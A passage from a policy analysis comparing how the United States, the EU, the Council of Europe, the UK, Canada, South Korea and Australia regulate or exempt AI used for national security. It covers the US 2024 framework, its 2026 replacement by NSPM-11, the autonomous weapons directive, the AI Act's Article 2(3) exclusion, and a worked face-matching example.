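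M-24-10 divided the uses that needed extra safeguards into "safety-impacting" ones, such as controlling an electrical grid, and "rights-impacting" ones, such as deciding who gets a government benefit. The framework had a single high-impact category, which included the uses on the civilian list only if they took place in the United States, affected "U.S. persons" or related to immigration. A use that affected only foreigners abroad could still count as high-impact under the general definition, but the agency did not have to presume that it did.

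The framework also listed dangers that would rarely arise in a civilian office, including AI that handles sensitive biological or nuclear materials, and malicious software that can rewrite itself and spread without human oversight. Rules written for national security can add this kind of coverage. For autonomous weapons, the framework deferred to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

### What agencies had to do, and who heard about it

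The engineering requirements in the two sets of minimum practices were nearly identical. Both required agencies to assess the AI's purpose, benefits, risks and data before using it, test it in realistic conditions, arrange an evaluation by someone who had not developed it, train its operators and monitor it once it was in use. The framework directed agencies to check whether a model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to guard against "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Agencies were also not to use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

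The two rulebooks gave different protections to the people affected by AI. For rights-impacting AI, M-24-10 required agencies to consult affected communities, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out. The framework kept versions of most of these duties for the government's own staff and job applicants, but gave outsiders much less protection. Agencies were to consider making their oversight officials responsible for ensuring adequate procedures for complaints and redress, but someone whom an algorithm had labelled a suspected terrorist had no right to be told or to appeal.

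Secrecy explains only part of that difference, because the framework covered immigration decisions, where applicants already know that the government has turned them down.

Waivers worked in much the same way on both sides. A chief AI officer could excuse a system from a practice after finding in writing that compliance would increase the risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The framework added a third ground, "exceptionally grave damage to national security". Its waivers expired after a year at most, although the officer could renew them, while M-24-10 set no time limit. Under the framework, the officer had to report a waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, whereas civilian agencies had 30 days to tell OMB.

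The public learned much less about the security side. Civilian agencies had to post their inventories and a summary of each waiver. Security agencies also had to inventory their high-impact uses each year, but the inventory went to the national security adviser. They had to publish the total number of waivers, any categories they had added to the banned and high-impact lists, and as much of their oversight officials' annual reports as secrecy allowed.

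Congress's one useful source of detail was the regular reports that civil liberties officers already made to its committees under a 2007 law. The framework required those officers to describe every waiver and its justification in the reports, so a committee could have found out which safeguards an agency had skipped and why. The framework gave committees no similar right to see the inventory itself.

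The 2024 framework was a serious separate regime. It matched the civilian rules on testing and went further on banned uses, but fell well short of them on public disclosure and the treatment of outsiders. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following its minimum practices, and a new president had taken office by then.

### The civilian replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which still governs civilian uses. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reported that the new memorandum directed agencies to remove barriers to AI while keeping "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy". It also kept the chief AI officers and created a council to coordinate them.

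Despite its language about barriers, OMB kept testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals. It merged the safety and rights categories into one high-impact category, as the security framework had done. It dropped the separate practices on algorithmic discrimination, opting out, and notifying people of adverse decisions, and it exempted small pilot projects under certain conditions. Dropping the notice requirement matters because people are unlikely to appeal against an algorithm they don't know about.

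Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following the new practices. NSM-25 and its framework stayed in force throughout that year, so a Trump memorandum governed the American government's civilian AI while a Biden framework governed its national security AI. On paper, the Biden framework had more bans.

### The Pentagon redefines responsible AI

The Pentagon changed course before the White House rescinded the framework. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One was a new AI strategy, signed by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth.

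One section of the strategy redefined "responsible AI". Defense One (2026) reported that the section ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and required the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The department also had to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covers a speech Hegseth gave three days later. He said "Gone are the days of equitable AI" and defined responsible AI more briefly, as AI that is "objectively truthful" and that the department uses securely and lawfully.

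This considerably changed the meaning of "responsible". In the Pentagon's 2020 principles, the word described people, who were to exercise judgement and remain answerable for what the AI did, whereas in 2026 it mostly described products, which should be truthful, secure and unrestricted. The 2020 principles also included things that the law did not spell out, such as traceable design and a way to switch a system off. Under the new definition, a lawful use of a secure and truthful model counts as responsible, with few further conditions.

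Defenders can reply that elected governments make the law, and that a software company has no better claim to decide how an army fights. This is a good argument against letting suppliers set the limits, but a weaker one against the department setting its own, which was the purpose of the 2020 principles.

The attack on "equitable" AI seems to rest partly on a misunderstanding. In the 2020 principles, the word referred only to unintended bias, which even an army that cares only about winning wants to avoid. The principle still applies to autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 reproduces all five of the 2020 principles and requires the AI in those weapons to be consistent with them.

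The strategy's Barrier Removal Board may matter more in practice. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive "any non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI. Most AI safeguards are non-statutory. The board presumably cannot cancel M-25-21, which comes from the White House, but it could apparently waive the department's own testing rules and directives. The 2024 framework also allowed waivers, but the chief AI officer had to justify each one with a risk assessment of the particular system.

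### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House did not list the associated guidance, but the framework is the obvious candidate, because it was written to carry out a section of NSM-25. Its bans, high-impact list, minimum practices and reporting duties ended with it. NSPM-11 did not affect laws, the Pentagon's own directives or the civil liberties officers whose posts Congress had created.

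The new memorandum has four "pillars". *Adoption* means removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source AI from various suppliers where possible, and building or customising it otherwise. *Assurance* means that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies should test it and protect it from outside interference, including interference by its suppliers. *Accountability* covers civil liberties and the duties of commanders.

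Critics sometimes understate how much the assurance pillar contains. The memorandum defines its terms, including "controllability", which it describes as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition is arguably broader than the 2020 principle of "governable" AI, which was about unintended behaviour. The White House also gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review and to draft baseline AI security practices.

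But these measures are mostly about whether the AI works and whether an enemy can tamper with it. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance, data loss and leaks, from causes such as malfunctions and attacks. It would not clearly cover officials using a working model to track members of a lawful protest group. Under the 2024 framework, that would have counted as misuse, and agencies needed a process for reporting and investigating it.

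The accountability pillar prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". They must also respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for making sure they do.

The surveillance ban adds very little, since it prohibits what is already unlawful or unauthorised. The clause on commanders is more valuable because it stops an officer from blaming the software. However, it makes commanders answerable to their own superiors, and the memorandum does not specify what evidence those superiors should receive. The 2024 framework also relied mainly on internal oversight, but it required risk assessments, inventories, waiver reports and protected channels for staff to raise concerns.

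Responsibility for testing has also moved. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body at NIST, the government's main contact for voluntary safety tests of the most advanced models. Those tests were to address civil rights as well as dangers such as cyberattacks, while security agencies ran classified tests in their own fields. NSPM-11 assigns the writing of test methods for national security AI to the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence. It makes sense for agencies that understand the missions to design the tests, but they have less reason than a civilian body to look for harm to outsiders.

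The table compares the rulebooks. "Later policy" means the governance policy that NSPM-11 told officials to write.

| Subject | M-24-10 (civilian, 2024) | NSM-25 framework (security, 2024) | M-25-21 (civilian, 2025) | NSPM-11 (security, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None listed | Nine | None listed | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful or unauthorised surveillance |
| Uses needing extra safeguards | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact, plus decisions about staff | High-impact | Later policy |
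| Testing | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Required in general terms |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later policy |
| Appeals for outsiders | Yes, for rights-impacting uses | No | Yes, when appropriate | Later policy |
| Waivers of safeguards | Reported to OMB, summaries published | Reported to the White House, totals published | Reported to OMB, summaries published | Later policy |
| AI use inventory | Public, with exceptions | Sent to the White House | Public, with exceptions | Later policy |

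### "To the extent appropriate"

Much therefore depends on the later policy from OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems. That policy "should maximize consistency" with the civilian requirements "to the extent appropriate".

Those two phrases are in tension. On a generous reading, the civilian rules are the default, and the drafters need a reason for each departure. But "appropriate" could also let them depart whenever they like, and the memorandum doesn't require them to explain or publish their departures.

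A faithful policy could in some ways protect people better than Biden's 2024 framework did. M-25-21 has appeals for members of the public, which the framework lacked. If the drafters extended these to classified systems, people outside the government could, for example, appeal immigration screening decisions.

Consistency with civilian rules could also protect people less. M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so a national security policy could be fully consistent with it and still have no rule on guessing people's religion from their faces or on nuclear weapons, which the civilian rules never needed to address. Consistency is therefore a good standard for testing and appeals, but a poor one for dangers that arise mainly in national security work.

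### The three documents due in September

The governance policy was due by about 3 September 2026, along with a classified annex and a revised Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no public sign of the governance policy. The committee may have issued it to agencies without publishing it. If it has not issued the policy, no government-wide minimum practices for AI in national security systems have replaced those that Trump rescinded in June.

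Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the annex exists, because it is classified. NSM-25 had a classified annex too.

There was no public sign of the revised directive either, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. That version is the most detailed American rule on military AI, and it is often misunderstood.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated a policy from 2012. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must also stay within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from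 the operator.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it. A weapon that changes substantially, for example to attack a different kind of target, must go through both stages again.

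Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human selects the targets, are exempt from this review. So are defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

Nothing in the directive requires a human to approve each attack, though officials have often said otherwise. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quoted an army colonel who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise the engagement, and replied that he was "simply wrong". A Defense Department official later made a similar claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may well describe how American forces operate today,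 but the directive doesn't require it, and the public could easily take the statement for a firmer guarantee than it is.

The main argument about the revision is over what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the definition depends on what a system does, although people tend to apply it to drones and missiles. Modern command software can combine sensor data, assign targets and recommend strikes, and may soon do all of this without an operator. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets once someone has activated it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update over a complete rewrite.

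CSIS has a strong point, since senior review of a drone is of limited use if the software that chooses its targets never gets the same review. But CSIS would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might cover a good deal of intelligence and planning software. Three of the department's most senior officials cannot review hundreds of programs that change every few weeks. The revised directive might need a lighter review for most software and a full one for software that can order a strike by itself.

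CSIS also notes that NSPM-11 puts the directive on a fixed schedule of yearly reviews for the first time. This would suit a fast-moving technology, but it would also give each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules.

The Pentagon is building the organisation that would use these weapons. Vincent obtained a memo dated 30 November that schedules the new command to reach its first operational stage by October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Its leaders wanted to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

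### Was the change justified?

In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

The first charge has some basis. Under the 2024 framework, chief AI officers had to "promote equity and inclusion" in their agencies' AI governance. But that was one item in a long list of duties, and the White House could have deleted it without changing the rules on testing or nuclear weapons. The charge about suppliers is harder to connect to the framework, because its minimum practices applied to every company's systems. Heavy testing requirements may favour large firms that can afford the paperwork, but the fact sheet did not include that argument or name a system that the rules had delayed.

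The fact sheet also contains some evidence against its own case. It cites as an achievement the Pentagon's agreements with eight leading AI companies, announced in May 2026, to put their products on classified networks. Those networks are national security systems, and Biden's framework was still formally in force that month. Rescinding its rules therefore does not look urgent, since either they did not prevent rapid adoption or nobody was giving them much attention.

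Outside experts disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described a sweeping revision of Biden's guardrails. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presented the administration as more careful than before, citing the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco) welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff.

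Much of this disagreement comes from comparing NSPM-11 with different earlier policies. It is more cautious than the administration's own hands-off policies of 2025, which Klare used for comparison, but it has fewer specific safeguards than the framework it replaced.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the memo a mixed review. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, saw "more continuity than change". He thought both presidents wanted humans to stay accountable for military AI, and that an update to the weapons directive was sensible and already on its way. But he doubted that the White House could be trusted, because an accountability system works only if the people running it respect checks and balances, and he thought the White House had spent eighteen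 months acting as though executive power had no limits.

Horowitz is right that the broad commitments are similar, but the detailed requirements differ, and his worry about trust makes those more important. A general instruction to respect civil liberties may be enough if officials are conscientious, but if they aren't, someone needs to be able to point to a test they skipped or a report they failed to file.

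Vinh Nguyen was more positive about the technical standard, which he called precise, but warned that it is only as good as the means of verifying it. He also noted that NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but does not settle whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. In practice, the executive branch will usually make that decision first, and in secret.

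EPIC's assessment was the most hostile. It complained mainly that Trump had removed a framework of concrete steps without supplying an equivalent. This was slightly unfair in June, because the memorandum ordered a new policy within 90 days. It looks fairer now that the deadline has passed and no policy has been published.

EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when noncitizens in the United States have rights too. Biden's framework had used "U.S. persons", which in surveillance law includes permanent residents. The change probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, which also protects noncitizens, and a president cannot repeal a privacy statute by memorandum. But an analyst who reads the memorandum for guidance might reasonably conclude that checking a model's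 effects on noncitizen residents is not a priority.

Both of the Council's experts wanted Congress more involved. Nguyen proposed writing the main parts of NSPM-11 into the annual defence and intelligence bills, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised weapons rules and money for independent evaluation. A statute would be harder to rescind than NSM-25 was, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. But Congress can't codify a weapons directive that hasn't appeared, and writing only NSPM-11's general language into law would not restore the specific safeguards of 2024.

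## How do the European Union and other countries exempt national security AI?

Most governments outside the United States have exempted national security AI in a sentence or two of a general rule, and few have written separate rules for it as detailed as the American framework of 2024. The wording of these exemptions matters because there may be no other AI rules for the systems they cover.

### The AI Act's exclusion, clause by clause

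Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act has three parts. The first, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act and leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected. This mostly repeats the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and which a regulation could not override. But the drafters added that the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity a state entrusts with the work, so it still covers a national security task that a government gives to a company.

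The second part matters most in practice. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because marketing and use count separately, the Act can cover a product's maker but not one of its customers. Suppose a company sells face-matching software to police forces and to an intelligence service. The company has to build the software to the Act's standards because it is not selling it exclusively for an excluded purpose. The intelligence service can use the software to look for spies without following the Act's rules for users.

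The third part covers systems that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU. If a company in Texas analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends the results to a European army, the Act does not apply, provided the army uses the results only for an excluded purpose.

The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security". During drafting, ECNL complained that putting "or" between "military" and "defence" implied they were different. The final text kept both words.

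The preamble's wording is also looser than the article's. Recital 24, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins by excluding systems used for these purposes, without the word "exclusively". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the article's stricter wording should prevail.

### When the purpose changes

Recital 24 is more useful on systems that move from one purpose to another:

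- If police, or a civilian agency, use a military system for their own work, the Act covers that use, even if it is temporary. The new user has to make sure that the system complies.
- If a company markets a system for both excluded and ordinary purposes, the Act covers the system and the company has to comply. A security agency's own use for national security stays outside.
- If an army or intelligence service takes up a civilian or police system for its own purposes, that use is outside the Act.

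The first rule could be hard to follow. Suppose an army lends a police force its vehicle-tracking software. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require the police to check that the software complies before they use it. But its maker never had to document the training data or test results to the Act's standard, and may not want to share them. The Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on a provider's legal duties, which a police force is poorly equipped to carry out.

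According to Verfassungsblog, companies that supply both civilian and national security customers will probably need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not, but a separate national security version is unlikely to be profitable. Selling the compliant version to everyone would be cheaper. Intelligence services would then benefit from the Act's requirements on accuracy and documentation without any legal duty to ask for them. They would still lack the safeguards that depend on the user, such as monitoring the system and assigning trained people to oversee it.

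### Police stay inside the Act

The Act still covers AI used in police and border work, and it treats many of these uses as high-risk. The high-risk uses include AI lie detectors and tools that assess the reliability of evidence, the risk that someone will reoffend, or an asylum application.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make these categories fairly hard to avoid. A supplier could not take a system off the list merely by requiring human involvement. Nor could it split a tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together as a single system. The categories also cover private firms that do the work on a public authority's behalf, which the Commission says is meant to prevent circumvention. The Act therefore covers a contractor that runs a watch list for the police, but not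 one that runs a similar list for an intelligence agency.

The EU's AI Act lets police disclose less about their high-risk systems than other public bodies do. Police register these systems in a closed section of the EU's database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and they enter fewer details. In an emergency, they can start using a high-risk system before the usual checks, but they must request authorisation without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

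These provisions weaken the argument that secrecy requires a full exclusion. Police also run undercover operations and investigate terrorists, and legislators addressed their need for secrecy by limiting who could read the register. They could have offered intelligence agencies the same arrangement, at least for testing and registration, if member states had been willing to accept any EU rule.

The Act also exempts foreign police who cooperate with European authorities under an international agreement, but only if their country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The exclusion for the EU's own intelligence agencies has no such condition.

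The boundary between police work and national security is still unclear. According to the Court of Justice, a threat to national security differs from the general and permanent risk of serious crime or disorder in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. Verfassungsblog points out that this distinction helps little when a company is designing a product, because nobody knows in advance what kind of threat a customer will face. Police and intelligence agencies also increasingly work together.

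Ireland and Denmark have further exceptions under old opt-outs from EU policy on justice. Ireland may decide not to apply the Act's limits on live facial recognition by police, and Denmark may decline to apply those limits and some other bans on police uses.

The AI Act gives public authorities until 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance, with a deadline at the end of that year for parts of the EU's large border and visa databases. The Act's bans apply in the meantime, and new systems have an earlier deadline. Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* argues that the police rules are full of loopholes, but it overstates one of them when it describes a "total exemption" until at least 2031 for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities. The delay of several years for existing databases is still a real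 gap, because they hold records on millions of travellers.

### How the exclusion entered the text

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and did not mention national security. The Slovenian presidency of the Council added national security to the exclusion in November 2021. The position that member governments agreed in December 2022 also excluded defence, and the exclusion applied regardless of what type of entity did the work. The European Parliament's June 2023 position kept the narrow military exclusion, but the governments largely got their version in the final negotiations in December 2023.

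EU governments had proposed an almost identical clause for a new e-privacy regulation after the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings on data retention, as Verfassungsblog recounts. The Commission withdrew the proposed regulation in 2025, but the similar clause in the AI Act had survived. This history suggests that the AI Act's clause was partly a response to the Court and had little to do with any special feature of AI.

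France seems to have pushed hardest for exemptions from the EU's AI Act. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and on interviews with people who attended. It concludes that France strategically engineered amendments that gave police and border officials ways around the Act's limits on surveillance in public places. Minutes of private meetings are good evidence of what each government wanted, and better than later public statements.

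Their conclusion about the effects is less well supported. They warned that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations and political protests. But the Court defines national security as concerning activities that could seriously destabilise a country, and very few protests come close to that. A government could still claim the exemption and leave others to challenge it in court. Verfassungsblog cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for governments invoking national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

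Opponents of the exclusion included ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They feared that governments would use it well beyond genuine national security, for example to manage borders. The member states had no common definition of national security, which made this more likely.

Recital 24 of the AI Act gives the supporters' case for the exemption, citing the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work and the national rules that already apply to it. The second reason depends on every member state having rules for AI in its intelligence services, which the Act does not require.

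### Can the Act exempt a private contractor?

Intelligence agencies often lack the money and staff to develop AI themselves, so it matters a lot how the law treats their suppliers. The main objection to exempting those suppliers is based on the Court of Justice's 2020 privacy rulings, which held that a security purpose did not exempt companies from EU law. According to Verfassungsblog, that case law is part of the EU's primary law and therefore ranks above the AI Act.

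But this does not mean the AI Act covers these contractors. The Court's 2020 reasoning depended on a clause about national security measures in the e-privacy directive. The AI Act has no equivalent clause, and its drafters wrote that the type of entity is irrelevant to the exemption. To apply the Act to contractors, the Court would probably have to strike out part of Article 2(3), and someone would first have to persuade it that the EU was obliged to regulate them.

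The Court could more easily narrow the exclusion through the word "exclusively". For instance, if a contractor used what it learned from an intelligence agency's data to improve a product it sold to supermarkets, it would be difficult to argue that the work served national security alone.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exclusion covers contractors. For example, the Act does not apply to a private operator running live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. The guidelines also cite the Court's 2020 ruling that a national security measure cannot exempt a state from EU law. The example is consistent with that ruling because the Act itself excludes the operator.

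EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply when a company or the police originally collected the data, which limits the effect of the AI Act's exemption. A contractor might then need a legal basis for using the data and have to assess the privacy risks, but it would not need to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

### What changed in 2026

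The AI Act's first major revision did not change the national security exclusion in Article 2(3). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one.

The EU delayed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk police and border systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, the main practical difference between police AI and intelligence AI is that the Act's bans apply to the police.

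The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement by February 2026. Responsibility for enforcement is split among many national bodies.

Hungary may provide the first serious test of the national security exclusion. A 2025 law lets its police use facial recognition to identify people who attend banned events, including Pride marches. According to Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*, ECNL and two other groups have urged the Commission to start legal proceedings. Hungary had not invoked the exclusion, though the article warns that it easily could. Hungary's case would be weak under the Court's definition, since a Pride march does not threaten the existence of the state, but a ruling might take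 years.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires states to make sure AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. Article 3 has different exemptions for national security and national defence.

A state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption is optional, so a government could still apply the treaty to its intelligence services. It is granted on the understanding that the exempt activities respect democratic institutions and comply with international law, including human rights law. Under the treaty's explanatory report, ordinary police work remains covered where national security is not at stake.

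The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not cover national defence, because the organisation's founding statute excludes defence from its work. States do not have to opt out or meet any conditions for this exclusion to apply. Defence remains subject to other international law, such as the law of armed conflict.

The condition on national security adds little, because states that have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights already have to obey it when they spy on people. Verfassungsblog finds the exemption hard to justify for this reason. The condition also does not require anyone to test an AI system or assess its impact. The modernised Convention 108 goes further by requiring independent review.

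The treaty's exemption is in one respect broader than the EU's. The AI Act exempts systems only if their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, whereas the treaty exempts activities "related to" protecting national security. The treaty's explanatory report narrows this difference by keeping dual-use systems in scope when their intended use is unrelated to national security.

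The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. None had ratified it by mid-2025.

Some countries outside Europe helped write it. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states in the negotiations, five of them in Latin America and the rest wealthy OECD members. None came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

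### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, so its armed forces need no exemption from one. They follow the defence ministry's 2022 AI policy.

Where defence is exempt from British legislation, the UK Ministry of Defence also aims for results that are "so far as practicable, at least as good as" those the legislation requires. This unusual promise is a sensible model for an exemption, because the civilian standard remains the target even when it is not legally binding. However, the promise is part of the ministry's policy on health, safety and the environment, and it only works where there is a civilian law to match, which there isn't for AI in general.

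The ministry decides how to apply its policy. Its second most senior civil servant, the second permanent secretary, oversees the ethical framework with advice from an outside panel, and each major branch has an official accountable for AI ethics. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". Operators could meet this requirement by setting a system's limits in advance instead of watching it in real time, for example on a ship that has to shoot down hypersonic missiles faster than a human can react.

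The policy does not cover the intelligence agencies outside the ministry. They have a separate data protection regime, with its own national security exemption.

### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to systems that make or support decisions about people. Departments must assess how serious a system's effects could be and apply stricter safeguards as the risk rises. As issued, the directive excluded "any National Security Systems".

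Like the American exemption, this one applies to individual systems, so the directive can cover the defence department's ordinary administrative systems. The department that runs a system is the first to judge whether it is exempt. The directive sets no substitute rules for exempt systems, although the independent National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine national security work in any department.

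Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have exempted AI based on which institution controlled it. The bill excluded any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, and the government could have added other departments by regulation. It died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

### South Korea

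South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to manage the risks of high-impact systems. The Act excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, but only if a presidential decree specifies it.

"Solely" works much like the EU's "exclusively". The decree is useful because an agency or its supplier cannot rely on its own view of what national security means. But the government can amend a decree without a vote in the legislature, so the exemption could grow fairly easily. The Act sets no other rules for the AI it excludes.

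### Australia

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. It does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community, which a 2018 statute defines to include the intelligence functions of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs. The exemption depends on which body uses the AI, so a payroll model in the defence department is exempt. Exempt bodies may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily.

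Defence, which is exempt from the general policy, issued its own in March 2026, about eighteen months after the general policy took effect. The government committed in 2020 to governance and ethical frameworks for AI in intelligence work, but the general policy exempts the intelligence agencies whether or not they have such a framework.

The exemption may not be very unpopular. Devitt and Copeland cite a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 Australians, who trusted research institutions and defence organisations the most to use AI and companies the least. That trust makes it easier for a government to exempt its armed forces, but it isn't evidence that they test their models properly.

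### Bare exclusions and substitutes

| Rule | What is exempt | Who decides | What replaces the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare exclusion** | | | |
| EU AI Act | AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Suppliers and users first, then national authorities and the courts | No EU rules on AI; national law varies |
| Council of Europe treaty, defence | All matters relating to national defence | The treaty itself | No AI rules; other international law applies |
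| Canada's directive | National security systems | The department, in the first instance | No AI rules in the directive; independent review of national security work |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for defence or national security that a decree specifies | The government, by presidential decree | No rules in the Act |
| Australia's policy, intelligence | The national intelligence community | The policy, using a statutory list | Voluntary adoption of the general policy |
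| **Exclusion with a partial substitute** | | | |
| Council of Europe treaty, national security | Activities related to protecting national security interests | Each state | Existing human rights law, with no specific AI safeguards |
| **Separate rules for defence** | | | |
| Australia's policy, defence | The whole defence portfolio | The policy itself | The defence department's policy of March 2026 |
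| United Kingdom, defence | Nothing, since there is no general AI statute | The defence ministry | The ministry's policy of 2022 |

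## What happens when one system, agency or supplier serves both sides?

All these exemptions work only if someone can tell a security use of AI from a civilian one. That is hard when the same model, agency or company serves both purposes, which is now common because governments buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to the public.

### One face-matching model, three uses

Suppose a company sells a model that compares a photo with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. A government first uses it to detect visa fraud by checking whether an applicant has applied before under another name.

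In the United States, face matching for visas is a civilian use if the model runs in an ordinary visa-processing system. M-25-21 applies, and the use is high-impact if a match is a principal basis for refusing the visa. The agency must then follow the minimum practices, including an appeal when appropriate, and list the model in its public inventory. But it need not tell the applicant that a face match contributed to the refusal, so an applicant matched to the wrong person may learn only that the officer suspects fraud. American courts also rarely review a consular officer's decision.

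The EU's AI Act treats a system that identifies people for visa purposes as high-risk, but not one that only verifies a travel document. EU law already gives people who are refused a short-stay visa the reasons and a right of appeal. From December 2027, an authority using a new identification system for visas will also have to tell applicants about it and, if they ask, explain its role in the decision.

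Border officers then use the same model to compare travellers' faces with a watch list of suspected terrorists. In the United States, M-25-21 still applies if the matching runs on an ordinary network, but not if the model is a component of a national security system. The government has not published the policy that should apply instead. In either case a traveller can complain to a federal redress programme, but the government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on a watch list.

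The European answer depends on the purpose of the search. The AI Act covers border police who use the list to enforce immigration and criminal law, even if some of the people on the list are terrorists. It does not cover an intelligence service that searches its own list solely to protect national security. The Act's limits on live facial recognition by police would not help the traveller, because they apply to publicly accessible places, which the preamble says do not include border control areas. Under data protection law the traveller can ask the police for the data they hold. If the police refuse, the data protection authority can check the file on the traveller's behalf.

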